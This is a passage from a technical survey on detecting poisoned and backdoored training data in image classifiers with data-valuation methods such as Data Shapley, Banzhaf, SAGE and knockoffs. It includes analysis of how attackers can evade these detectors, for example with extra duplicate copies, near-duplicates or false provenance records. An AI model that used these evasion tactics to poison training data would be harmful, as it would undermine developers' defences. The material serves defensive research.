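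Lin and colleagues set the number of models using the true number of poisoned examples, which an investigator would not know. Khaddaj and colleagues make the same objection. Recall on CIFAR-10 is also a concern, because missing 41% of 20 poisoned images leaves eight in the training set, which might be enough to keep the backdoor working. To find out, an investigator would have to remove the flagged images, retrain the model and try the failing input again.

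Knockoffs also don't distinguish malicious examples from innocent ones. They limit the number of flagged examples that had no effect on the answer. When Lin and colleagues traced ordinary mistakes on unpoisoned data, the method returned normal photographs that looked similar to the misclassified one. Someone still has to examine the flagged examples and where they came from. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed that people who supply training data can manipulate attribution scores.

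### Searching for the target of an attack

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) somewhat relaxes the need for a known failure by looking for inputs that appear to be the target of an attack. If an attacker can add only a few training examples, each must have a strong influence on the target. Most ordinary inputs have many weak influences and few strong ones. An input with unusually many strong influences is therefore suspicious, even if no one has noticed that the model's answer is wrong.

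Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate influence from a single training run. At several points during training, they compare the gradient for each training example with the gradient for the input being examined. Older estimators of this kind often miss poison because a model has small gradients on examples it has already learned well, which can include poisoned ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd rescale the gradients to correct for this. Their method often found every malicious example without flagging any clean ones, and it worked on images, speech and text. Finding one target input was enough to disable a backdoor for almost all the others.

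This approach needs no clean validation data, but the inputs that the defender checks must include at least one target. The attacker may supply one by using the trigger after the model is released, but before then there may be no triggered input to check. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* reports that this method and another tracing method did less well when the classes in the training data were unbalanced.

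### When a backdoor looks like a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can find backdoors from the training data alone without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with two demonstrations on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on this data tended to classify other animals as cats when they wore hats. But a dataset could include cats in hats for innocent reasons, and it would teach a model the same association.

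The second demonstration left the training data unchanged. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of a fish still made a model classify the photograph as a tennis ball, so the ball worked like a backdoor trigger that nobody had planted. Any rule that flags training examples because they teach the model such a shortcut would also have to flag genuine photographs of tennis balls.

Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, which an attacker who knows it can try to violate. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, and others assume that the trigger is small. Data Shapley with a clean validation set assumes that poisoned examples are worse for clean accuracy than other examples, and a clean-label attack can avoid this. Evidence from outside the training examples may still help. For example, a developer might know that all the photographs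 of cats in hats came from one new account, which the photographs themselves don't show.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature as anything that is either present in an input or absent from it. Let g(k) be the model's average output for examples with the feature, when it has trained on exactly k other examples with that feature. The output here is a measure of how strongly the model favours the example's given label. The strength of the feature is

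$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

This is an average marginal contribution whose utility is the model's output on examples that share the feature. The assumption is reasonable because it follows from what the attacker needs. Without poison, the model should not respond to the trigger, so g starts low. With all the poison included, the model does respond, so g ends high and must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could use that one instead.

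To find the strongest feature, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each training image, they fitted a linear model that predicts the output on that image from which other images were in the training subset. This gives a table of every image's effect on every other image. Poisoned images strengthen each other's labels through the trigger, so they form a block in the table with unusually high totals. Finding the best block exactly is computationally infeasible, so they ran a simple search many times from random starting points and scored each image by how often it ended up in the resulting block.

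This method can screen data even when the defender knows of no failure, because the poisoned training images contain the trigger. They serve as the triggered validation inputs the defender would otherwise lack.

The scores' AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 across the eight attacks. Khaddaj and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in one case, and retrained. The table shows accuracy on triggered images for five of the attacks. Inverse Self-Paced Learning is an earlier defence that assumes poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean images.

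| Attack | Share poisoned | No defence | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 1.5% | 20% | 86% | 85% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 5% | 11% | 85% | 84% |
| Clean-label, images also altered adversarially | 5% | 42% | 86% | 85% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 72% | 82% | 84% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 52% | 71% | 85% |

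The earlier defence was slightly better on the first three attacks and clearly worse on the last. This fits the argument about clean validation data. When the attacker adds only a trigger, the model can still learn something useful from the rest of the photograph, so the assumption behind the earlier defence is wrong.

The strongest-feature method lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. With 1.5% of the images poisoned and 10% removed, at least 85% of the removed images were clean. The method also cannot show that a dataset is free of poison, since every dataset has some strongest feature.

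It also failed at first on one attack, in which 2,500 images were poisoned. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 of them, so many that adding one more made no difference. The measured strength of the trigger was essentially zero, and ranking images by it gave an AUC of only 0.61. With subsets of 30% of the data, the AUC rose to 0.99. Data Shapley averages over all subset sizes, which would avoid the trial and error of finding the right one, but estimating that average for 50,000 images takes a lot of computation.

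### Detectors that do without valuation

Many detectors for image classifiers don't measure how an example affects a model's performance. Deep k-NN, for instance, flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in a network's embedding. This can catch an image of a frog that an attacker has altered to look like a cat to the network. The survey of backdoor defences reports very high detection rates for Deep k-NN on attacks of this kind. But in newer tests in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), it found an average of only 34 to 115 of 500 feature-collision images, depending on how much the attacker had altered them.

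SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, compares each training image with a few that an expert has already checked. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, there were 22 of these: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisoned ones. The suspicion score of image i is

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j \exp\bigl(\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)\bigr)\,g_j}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)\bigr)}$$

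The sums run over the checked images, and g is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The similarity comes from a network trained on a separate dataset, and τ controls how much more the most similar images count. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5, that is, if poisoned images account for at least half of the total weight.

For three types of clean-label attack without triggers, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and removed 1.5% to 2% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean. The cleaning cut the attacks' success rate from between 15% and 100% of trials to at most 5%. Training the similarity network took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and scanning 50,000 images took four minutes. This is a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train the 2,500 or more models that the AME required for CIFAR-10.

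SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors. Their success rates fell from about 90–94% to 13–46%, so an attacker could still use some of them fairly reliably. Another detector, FLARE, cut the rates to 10% or less, but it discarded so much good data that the models' accuracy on clean images was only 46–55%.

SAGE also needs confirmed poisoned images to start with, and these are hard to find by looking. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose labels were unchanged. The AME has high precision but lower recall, so after an incident an investigator could use it to trace a few poisoned images, have an expert confirm them, and then use similarity to search for the ones it missed. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested this combination.

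## What do duplicates and near-duplicates do to the values?

Training sets often contain exact duplicates and near-duplicates. Popular text appears on many web pages, developers add altered copies of images to enlarge a dataset, and an attacker may plant dozens of examples that train the model to respond to the same trigger. Near-duplicates look different but have almost the same effect on the model. Photographs of different dogs with the same red square in the corner are one example.

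Duplicates change Data Shapley values because an example's marginal contribution depends on what is already in the subset. For a harmful example, the size of the change depends on how the harm grows with the number of copies. Extra copies may add no harm, each copy may add as much as the one before, or the harm may begin only once there are enough copies.

### When extra copies add no harm

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study an assumption they call replication redundancy, under which a copy adds nothing once another copy is in the subset. In any random order of arrival, only the first copy then gets any credit. All the copies are equally likely to be first, so they have equal values. The first of several copies also tends to arrive sooner than a lone example would, so it usually joins a smaller subset.

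Suppose that a training set has n examples and someone adds k extra copies of one of them. Let z(c) be that example's average marginal contribution to subsets of c other examples in the original set. The k + 1 copies then have a total value of

$$\phi^{\text{tot}}(k)=\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\alpha_c^{k}\,z(c),\qquad \alpha_c^{k}=\frac{k+1}{n+k}\binom{n-1}{c}\binom{n+k-1}{c}^{-1}$$

With three examples and no copies, the weights α on subsets of 0, 1 and 2 others are all 1/3. Adding one copy changes them to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In Han and colleagues' example, a player's average contributions to subsets of these sizes are 3, 2 and 1, so copying the player raises its value from 2 to a combined 7/3 for the player and its copy. They state the formula for utilities with diminishing returns, but the derivation doesn't use that condition, so the formula also applies to harmful examples.

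The table applies it to two harmful examples, each with a value of −0.02 before copying. One does no damage on its own, perhaps because a model trained on a single example performs at chance anyway. The other does most of its damage on its own, because clean examples outweigh it in larger subsets.

| | Harm grows with subset size | Harm fades with subset size |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution when joining 0, 1 and 2 others | 0, −0.02, −0.04 | −0.04, −0.02, 0 |
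| Value without copies | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Two copies, total | −0.0133 | −0.0267 |
| Two copies, each | −0.0067 | −0.0133 |
| Ten copies, total | −0.0036 | −0.0364 |
| Ten copies, each | −0.0004 | −0.0036 |

Either way, each copy looks less harmful than the original did. When the harm grows with subset size, the copies' total harm also shrinks, because copying moves the weight to small subsets, where the example does little damage. As the number of copies increases, their total value approaches the example's contribution to the empty set, which is 0 in one column and −0.04 in the other.

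Mislabelled examples mostly resemble the right-hand column, because they stand out mainly in small subsets. Their total value across a group of copies can be a clearer signal than the value of a lone example. The weights for 16 redundant copies are exactly those of Beta(16,1), which did best in Kwon and Zou's label-flip tests, but each copy gets only a sixteenth of the total.

A nearest-neighbour classifier with K = 1 meets the assumption exactly, because a second copy of the nearest example has the same label as the first. In the earlier five-example calculation, the mislabelled example 2 had a value of −0.25. If the training set contains two copies of it, the same recursion gives each a value of −0.133. With ten copies, each gets −0.014.

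Han and colleagues tested the assumption that a copy of data adds no value when the same data is already present, using neural networks trained on forest data and two sets of photographs. Several players held the same block of data, and once one of them was included, the others added almost nothing. This supports the assumption for large blocks of useful data, but a single harmful example may behave differently.

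### When every copy does further harm

Suppose instead that each copy lowers accuracy by 0.001, whatever else is in the subset. Each copy's marginal contributions are then all −0.001, so its Shapley value is −0.001 however many copies there are, and ten copies have a total value of −0.01. Each copy's Banzhaf value and leave-one-out score are also −0.001, because any average of identical numbers equals that number.

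In this case, duplicating poisoned data does more damage but doesn't help the attacker hide it, because each copy is as easy to detect as the original was.

### When the harm needs a minimum number of examples

Many attacks work only if the training set contains enough poisoned examples. Suppose it contains K of them, and the backdoor lowers utility by 1 as soon as m are present. In every random order, the poisoned example that brings the number to m gets a credit of −1, and the others get nothing. Each of the K is equally likely to be that example, so each has a value of −1/K, whatever m is.

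With 40 poisoned examples and a threshold of 30, as in the earlier truncation example, each poisoned example has a value of −0.025. An attacker who plants 400 makes the backdoor harder to remove and shrinks each value to −0.0025. With K poisoned examples, each one receives its −1 in only one of every K orders, so its value becomes harder to estimate as K grows.

If the number of poisoned examples, K, exceeds the number the backdoor needs, m, every poisoned example has a leave-one-out score of 0, because removing one still leaves enough for the backdoor to work. If K equals m, each scores −1. An attacker who knows m can therefore defeat leave-one-out by adding one extra poisoned example.

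This calculation also applies if the poisoned examples are 40 different photographs, as long as each counts equally towards the threshold.

### What copies do in real training

Most learning algorithms minimise the average loss over the training set, where the loss L measures the model's error on one example. If example z appears r times among N examples, the average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[r\,L(z)+\sum_{\text{other examples }j}L(z_j)\Bigr]$$

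Training on r copies of an example has the same effect as training on one copy with r times the usual weight. In *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024) use this to show that when someone copies an entire dataset once, the originals and the copies each get half of the total value. The average loss doesn't change, so neither does the trained model. Copying only one example does change the average loss and pulls the model towards that example.

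The distance between training and validation data that *LAVA* uses behaves similarly. Repeating a whole dataset up to five times did not change the distance, but copying a single example many times increases it.

Extra weight can do roughly proportional damage as long as the copies are a small part of the data. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study utilities that change smoothly with the mix of data. They prove that when there are many data sources, the Shapley value of a source with r examples is close to

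$$\frac{r}{\bar n}\cdot s\cdot\frac{1}{I}\sum_{j=1}^{I-1}\frac{1}{j}$$

Here, I is the number of sources, n̄ is their average size, and s measures how the utility responds when the mix shifts slightly towards this source. With 1,000 sources that average one example each, the formula gives about 0.0075s for a source with a single example and 0.075s if the source repeats that example ten times. This is consistent with every copy keeping its full score.

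However, the damage eventually stops growing as more copies are added. For example, a classifier might take a majority vote among the five nearest training examples. If one of the five is mislabelled, the other four outvote it, and if there are two copies, the correct labels still win three to two. A third copy changes the prediction, and further copies make no difference. The number of copies needed varies across the inputs in a validation set, so the total harm may rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off.

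Suppose that the harm depends only on how many of the K harmful examples are present, and not on the clean ones. Let h(j) be the change in utility when there are j of them, with h(0) = 0. Then, for each harmful example,

$$\text{Shapley value}=\frac{h(K)}{K},\qquad \text{leave-one-out score}=h(K)-h(K-1)$$

Data Shapley divides the total harm equally among the duplicates, however it built up as copies were added. Leave-one-out measures only the harm added by the last copy, which is close to zero if the harm has levelled off.

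The backdoor experiments described earlier suggest that this often happens, because in two of them adding or removing one poisoned image made almost no difference. Successful backdoors therefore look most like the threshold game with far more poison than necessary. A few scattered labelling errors in a large dataset are probably closer to the case where every copy does further harm.

How much each copy contributes also depends on when the model sees it. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a dataset adds 5 units of utility at the start of training and an identical dataset adds only 1 unit later. If the second dataset would also have added 5 units at the start, Data Shapley gives each 3. In-Run Data Shapley instead follows one actual training run and can include an interaction term for overlap between examples.

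### Why a fix for data markets hides harmful copies

Much of the research on copying comes from data markets, where sellers might copy data to get more money. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives a simple case in which two sellers offer identical data and each gets half of the payment. If one of them adds a second copy, that seller has two of the three identical items and gets two-thirds of the payment.

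Han and colleagues show that Shapley never penalises a seller for copying their own data if the copies are redundant and the utility has diminishing returns. With diminishing returns, useful data adds the most utility to small subsets, and copying makes Shapley give those subsets more weight. With each copy, the seller's total payment rises towards the utility of their data on its own.

The Banzhaf value works differently because it gives every subset the same weight. A redundant copy contributes only to subsets that contain none of the other copies. If there are k others, that is true of one subset in 2ᵏ, so

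$$\text{value of each copy}=\frac{\text{original value}}{2^{k}},\qquad \text{total}=\frac{k+1}{2^{k}}\times\text{original value}$$

Under the Banzhaf value, one extra copy leaves the seller's total unchanged, and further copies reduce it. With ten copies in all, each has 1/512 of the original value, and together they have about 2% of it. In Han and colleagues' experiments, copying increased a seller's share of the payments under Shapley but not under Banzhaf.

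This is good for a market because it removes the reward for copying. It is a serious problem for detection because the formula shrinks negative values in the same way. A harmful example's Banzhaf value would shrink from −0.02 to about −0.00004 if an attacker submitted it ten times and the copies were redundant. Leave-one-out is even easier to fool, since one extra copy brings the example's score to zero.

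In the threshold game, the Banzhaf value depends on how much poison the attack needs. Each poisoned example gets −1 multiplied by the share of subsets that contain exactly m − 1 of the others. The table shows the values for 40 poisoned examples:

| Number needed for the attack | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.025 | about −2 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| 20 | −0.025 | −0.125 | 0 |
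| 30 | −0.025 | −0.0012 | 0 |
| 40 | −0.025 | about −2 × 10⁻¹² | −1 |

Banzhaf gives the strongest signal when the attack needs about half of the poison to work, because most subsets contain about half of it. When the attack needs much less or much more, the signal almost disappears. A defender rarely knows in advance how much the attack needs, so Shapley is the safer choice here.

Han and colleagues also designed a Robust Shapley value, which sharply reduces the weight on subsets much smaller than half of the training set. This removes sellers' incentive to copy their data, but it also discards much of the evidence that separates mislabelled examples from clean ones, so a rule that works well for paying sellers can be a poor detector.

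### How duplicated clean data crowds the low end

Duplication lowers the values of useful examples too. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) analyses a training set of clusters of interchangeable examples. A cluster contributes a positive utility u if at least one of its members is present, and further members add nothing. If the cluster has n members, each has a Shapley value of u/n and a Banzhaf value of u/2ⁿ⁻¹. Each has a leave-one-out value of 0 if n is greater than 1.

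They illustrate this with eight examples in clusters of three, two, two and one. If each cluster contributes 0.25 to the utility, each example's Shapley value is 0.083 in the largest cluster, 0.125 in the two clusters of two, and 0.25 in the cluster of one. Deleting the three lowest-valued examples would remove the entire largest cluster and lower the utility by 0.25. Keeping one example from each cluster and deleting the other four would not lower the utility at all.

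The bias in the Shapley values disappears if each cluster is as common in the validation set as in the training set. The cluster of three then contributes three-eighths of the utility, the clusters of two contribute two-eighths each, and all eight examples have a value of 0.125. The Banzhaf values are still lower in the largest cluster.

Brajovic and colleagues saw signs of the problem on real data. They trained new models on only the 5% of examples with the highest Banzhaf values. On four of six datasets, these models were less accurate than models trained on a random 5%. The biggest difference was on the Nomao dataset, where accuracy was 66% with the Banzhaf selection and 79% with the random one.

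On CIFAR-10, selection by Banzhaf value beat random selection until about half of the data was removed. After that, values estimated from 10,000 models did much worse than random selection, while those estimated from 1,000 models stayed slightly ahead of it. Since the better estimates gave worse results, this suggests a fault in the values themselves, not just errors in estimating them.

The crowding of values near zero causes two problems for someone looking for harmful data. First, a rule that flags the lowest-valued tenth will start flagging duplicated clean examples once no harmful ones are left. Second, the gap between clean and harmful examples shrinks, because duplication moves both towards zero from opposite sides. Suppose a clean example has a value of 0.001 and a harmful one has −0.001. If each becomes ten copies that share the same total, the values become 0.0001 and −0.0001, and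 the gap shrinks from 0.002 to 0.0002.

Brajovic and colleagues propose a selection method that keeps a separate score for each validation example and limits the credit the selected data can get for helping with any one of them. In the cluster model, a suitable limit prevents the method from deleting a whole cluster if the selection is large enough to include one example from each. This protects useful data that is common, but it doesn't identify harmful data.

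### Removing duplicates first

The simplest remedy is to remove all but one copy of each example before computing the values. If the copies are redundant, this restores the full value of −0.02 in the two cases from the first table. It also stops exact copies of clean examples from taking up places among the lowest values.

If copies act as extra weight, however, removing them changes the model. Suppose an attack needs ten copies of one example. After deduplication only one remains, the attack fails, and the example's value may be zero. That value is right for a developer who will train on the deduplicated data, but an investigator who wants to know why a model trained on all ten copies misbehaved should keep the copies and add up their values.

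Near-duplicates are the main weakness of this remedy. An attacker can evade exact matching by changing one pixel or one word in each copy. Han and colleagues show that such changes need not alter the values much. Suppose an altered copy contributes the same as the original when no other copy is present, and otherwise changes the utility by at most ε in either direction. By their argument, the total value of k + 1 altered copies then differs from that of k + 1 exact copies by at most (k + 1)ε. With ten copies and an ε of 0.0001, the difference is at most 0.001. Each copy that escapes deduplication can still have a very low score.

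Looser matching catches more of these but may also delete useful variety. It still works poorly when the examples share only a trigger. Forty photographs of different dogs with a small red square may look no more alike than any other forty photographs of dogs. They are similar in their effect on the model, which comparing their pixels barely measures.

### Scoring groups

An analyst can also group suspected duplicates into a cluster and treat the cluster as a single player that joins or leaves a subset as a whole. If the cluster contains all 40 poisoned examples in the threshold game, its value is −1, compared with −0.025 for each example valued separately. Removing the cluster and retraining directly tests whether it does harm, which removing one copy at a time cannot do.

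The result depends on how many of the poisoned examples the cluster contains. Suppose that the attack needs 30 poisoned examples, and that clustering groups 20 of the 40 together and leaves the other 20 as individual players. The cluster brings the total to 30 or more if at least ten of the individual examples arrive before it, which happens in 11 of its 21 equally likely positions among them. Its value is therefore −11/21, or −0.52, while each individual poisoned example has a value of −0.024. The cluster is easy to spot, and removing it leaves only 20 poisoned examples, too few for this attack.

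Clusters that are too broad can hide poisoned examples among clean ones. If 90 clean photographs add 0.0001 each and ten poisoned ones in the same cluster subtract 0.0005 each, the cluster has a total value of 0.004 and looks useful.

A group's value can also change when someone divides the other data differently, as Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. They fine-tuned an image generator on 30 logo images from each of four brands and valued the groups by how well the model generated each brand's logo. Splitting the Google images and the Sprite images each into groups of 20 and 10 raised those brands' shares, although the images were the same. For Vodafone's logo, Google and Sprite even received higher shares than Vodafone.

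The choice of groups also affected which data had the highest value in a set of 442 diabetes patients. The researchers grouped the patients in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index, and young, middle-aged and old patients each ranked highest under at least one grouping. An analyst who ranks data sources this way might blame a different source after redrawing the groups.

Lee and colleagues prove that only one rule avoids this problem while also meeting group versions of the Shapley axioms. It defines a group's value as the sum of its members' individual Data Shapley values:

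$$\phi(G)=\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i$$

Grouping works well in the threshold game. A group that contains all the poison has a value of −1, and a group with half of it has −0.5, regardless of how the analyst groups everything else. Grouping does not recover the full original value when copying has reduced the total, as in the left-hand column of the first table.

Adding up separate estimates of the values in a group can give an inaccurate total, so Lee and colleagues estimate the total directly. For a group that makes up a fixed share of the training set, the number of utilities they need grows only slightly faster than n, compared with about n² when they estimate the values one by one. Their guarantee assumes that pairs of examples interact very little in large subsets. It doesn't cover a backdoor with a sharp threshold, which violates this assumption, although the estimates may still be good.

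Group values can help with near-duplicates that no matching method finds, if the data can be grouped another way, such as by account. If one account supplied all 40 poisoned photographs, its value is −1 plus the value of its clean data, even if the photographs have nothing visible in common. If the attacker spreads the photographs across 40 accounts, they lower each account's value by only 0.025. Lee and colleagues regard copying as an open problem and call removing duplicates beforehand an ad-hoc remedy.

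*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes an earlier proposal for data markets that shrinks Shapley values according to how similar the data are. This could cover near-duplicates, because similarity is a matter of degree. But shrinking a negative value brings it closer to zero, so the method would make poisoned near-duplicates even harder to find. A detector would instead have to add together the values of similar examples, which requires a measure of similarity that reflects what the model learns from them.

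### Valuing originals before copies

Asymmetric Data Shapley, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, drops the requirement that identical examples get identical values. It uses only those orders in which all the originals come before all the copies. Let A be the set of originals and B the set of copies or altered versions. The value of an example i in B is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{S\subseteq B\setminus\{i\}}\binom{|B|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[U(A\cup S\cup\{i\})-U(A\cup S)\bigr]$$

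This is the ordinary Shapley formula, except that every original is already in the training set. The originals get the values they would have had without the copies.

A harmful original therefore keeps its value of −0.02 however many redundant copies someone adds, while each copy gets a value of 0. If an analyst deletes only the example with the negative value, a copy can do the same damage. To prevent this, the analyst would have to delete everything derived from the flagged example or recompute the values after each deletion.

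With a threshold of 30, ten poisoned originals and 30 altered copies, the values are reversed. The originals get 0 because they are too few to trigger the attack on their own, and the copies get −1/30 each. Deleting the copies stops the attack. If each copy instead adds the same amount of harm, originals and copies have the same negative value.

Asymmetric values help developers check the altered examples they create. Zheng and colleagues generated extra training data for three datasets, including rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits. Removing the generated examples with the lowest asymmetric values improved accuracy more than removing those with the lowest ordinary Data Shapley values. The developer already knows which original each example came from, so the method doesn't need to match them and can handle near-duplicates that look quite different from their source.

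More recent versions handle more complicated histories. The framework in *Rethinking Data Value* takes the order from records such as timestamps and processing logs and, if the records allow several orders, measures how much the values vary across them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, combine fixed rules about order with adjustable weights, which can reflect how much the analyst trusts each contributor. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains that order protects the original contributor because the original is always present when the copier's contribution is measured.

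All of these methods need to know which example came first. Text collected from the web often has no reliable history, and an attacker has no reason to provide one. An attacker who can supply false records might even benefit from the method, because if the records list 39 redundant poisoned examples as coming from one original, all 39 get a value of zero.

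## How much does sampling error blur the ranking?

Duplication brings the values of clean and harmful examples closer together, and random error can then put them in the wrong order. Even without duplicates, the values are small enough for slight errors to matter. If 1,000 examples together raise accuracy by 0.4, their average value is 0.0004. If a million examples produce the same gain, it is 0.0000004. One more correct answer on a validation set of 1,000 examples raises accuracy by 0.001, which is 2.5 times the average value in the smaller training set and 2,500 times that in the larger one.

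Averaging can recover effects much smaller than 0.001, but only if the errors cancel out. There are four main sources of error:

| Source of error | Why it arises | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few orders | An example's marginal contribution depends on which examples come before it | More orders |
| Finite validation set | The validation examples are only a sample of the inputs that matter | More validation examples |
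| Training randomness | Training twice on the same data gives two different models | More training runs |
| Truncation | The algorithm replaces late contributions with zeros | A smaller tolerance, or complete orders |

More orders do nothing about a small validation set or truncation, so estimates can settle down and still be wrong.

### A guarantee for the worst case

Suppose every marginal contribution lies between −r and r. In permutation sampling, each random order gives an example one credit, and the credits from T orders are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits the chance that the estimated value is wrong by e or more:

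$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge e\bigr)\le 2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{Te^2}{2r^2}\Bigr)$$

With n examples, the chance that at least one estimate is this far off is at most n times as large. Setting that limit equal to an acceptable failure probability d and solving for T gives

$$T=\frac{2r^2}{e^2}\ln\frac{2n}{d}$$

*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) had used the inequality for a single player, and Jia and colleagues extend it to a whole training set. Their theorem limits the square root of the sum of the squared errors instead of the largest error, which requires n times as many orders.

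Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so r = 1. For 1,000 examples, an error of at most 0.001 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about 21 million orders, or 21 billion training runs without truncation. That isn't enough, because an error of 0.001 is larger than the average value of 0.0004. Reducing the error to 0.0001 would take 2.1 billion orders.

### The usual standard error

The formula gives such large numbers because it allows for contributions that swing between −1 and 1. Most examples change accuracy by far less. If an example's credits have a standard deviation of s across orders, the standard error of its estimated value is

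$$\text{standard error}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.01, 10,000 orders give a standard error of 0.0001. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, about 1,650 orders, rather than 21 million, are enough to bring all 1,000 estimates within 0.001 with 95% probability. An analyst can estimate the standard deviation from the credits already recorded.

How small the error has to be depends on the gap between good and bad examples. Suppose that 10% of the 1,000 examples are mislabelled, and that each clean example has a true value of 0.0004 and each mislabelled one −0.0004. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the results would be:

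| Orders | Standard error | AUC | Clean examples with a negative estimate | Share of negative estimates that are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 34% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.96 | 10% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | above 0.999 | 0.003% | over 99% |

After 1,000 orders the ranking is good enough to start checking labels from the bottom up, but half of the negative estimates still belong to clean examples, so it is too early to delete every example with a negative estimate. Halving the error always takes four times as many orders. The true values of real examples also vary, and estimates for those with values close to zero will keep changing sign for much longer.

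### Sharp thresholds need many more orders

The standard deviation can be much larger when an example rarely affects the result but has a large effect when it does. In the threshold game from earlier, with 250 poisoned examples, each one gets a credit of −1 only when it completes the backdoor, so its value is −1/250, or −0.004.

A poisoned example looks harmless until it has completed the backdoor in at least one order. When j of the 250 have not yet done so, the next order reveals one of them with probability j/250, which takes 250/j orders on average. The average number of orders needed to reveal them all is therefore

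$$250\Bigl(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{250}\Bigr)\approx 1{,}525$$

The last few take up much of this time. After 1,000 orders, about 98% of the poisoned examples have already received a negative credit.

Measuring the values accurately takes more orders. With K poisoned examples and T orders, the relative standard error of each value is √((K − 1)/T). For a relative error of 10%, T must be 100(K − 1), or about 25,000 orders when K is 250. If an attacker plants ten times as much poison, the same relative accuracy takes about ten times as many orders.

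If the backdoor forms gradually, far fewer orders are enough. Suppose the harm grows by 0.01 with each of the first 100 poisoned examples in an order, and the remaining 150 add nothing. Each poisoned example still has a value of −0.004, but it is now credited with −0.01 in 40% of the orders instead of −1 in 0.4% of them. About 150 orders then give a relative error of 10%.

If the threshold is sharp, an analyst also needs fewer training runs within each order. As long as the backdoor stays active once it has formed, bisection can find the example that completes it. The analyst trains on the first half of the order, tests for the backdoor, and keeps halving the part that contains the change. For a million training examples, this takes about 20 runs per order instead of a million, so 1,525 orders would need about 30,000 runs. The analyst still has to know how to test for the backdoor.

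The total value of all 250 examples has no sampling error in this game, because their credits add up to −1 in every order. An analyst who already suspects a particular account or cluster needs far fewer orders to value it as a group than to value its members separately.

### Errors that more orders do not remove

The validation set also limits accuracy. Suppose a training example affects only 1% of the inputs the model will receive, and raises the average chance of a correct answer on those by 0.05. Its value across all inputs is then 0.0005. A validation set of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the affected ones, in which case the example's measured value is exactly zero, however many orders the analyst runs. With 1,000 validation inputs, the standard error from the choice of inputs alone is about 0.00016.

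KNN-Shapley has the same problem, because its values are exact only for the validation set supplied.

Linearity makes it possible to measure the error with little computation and no further training. The analyst saves each training example's value for every validation example separately, draws validation examples at random with replacement, and recalculates each training example's average. Repeating the last two steps a few hundred times shows how much the ranking depends on which inputs happened to be in the validation set.

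Resampling does not reveal a systematic fault in the validation data. Shen and colleagues found that values shrank when the validation inputs were noisy, and traced this to changes in which training examples were the nearest neighbours. For validation inputs near the boundary between two classes, noise made positive and negative contributions cancel and narrowed the range of values. For inputs further from the boundary, it mainly reduced the number of training examples with positive values. More validation inputs with the same noise would probably give more precise estimates of the distorted values.

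Truncation has a similar effect. Under Ghorbani and Zou's stopping rule, the credits discarded in each order must add up to less than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the average discarded credit is at most 0.00001 per example, which looks negligible.

But large positive and negative credits can cancel in the total. Suppose ten harmful examples each lower accuracy by 0.001 when they join a large subset, and clean examples offset the loss. If every order stops after a quarter of the examples, each harmful one falls in the discarded part three-quarters of the time. Truncation then raises its estimated value by 0.00075, almost twice the average value of 0.0004. Sampling more orders reduces the random error but not this bias, because every order is truncated in the same way.

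### Training randomness

Neural networks start from random parameters and see the data in random batches, so the same training set can produce models with different accuracies. Suppose these accuracies have a standard deviation of σ. A marginal contribution is the difference between two of them, so its variance across orders becomes

$$s^2=s_{\text{order}}^2+2\sigma^2$$

If random ordering and training randomness each contribute a standard deviation of 0.01, the variance is three times as large as it would be without training randomness, so the analyst needs 30,000 orders instead of 10,000 for a standard error of 0.0001.

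Training several models on each subset and averaging their accuracies reduces the effect of training randomness. For the same number of training runs, drawing new orders is better because it also averages out the variation between orders.

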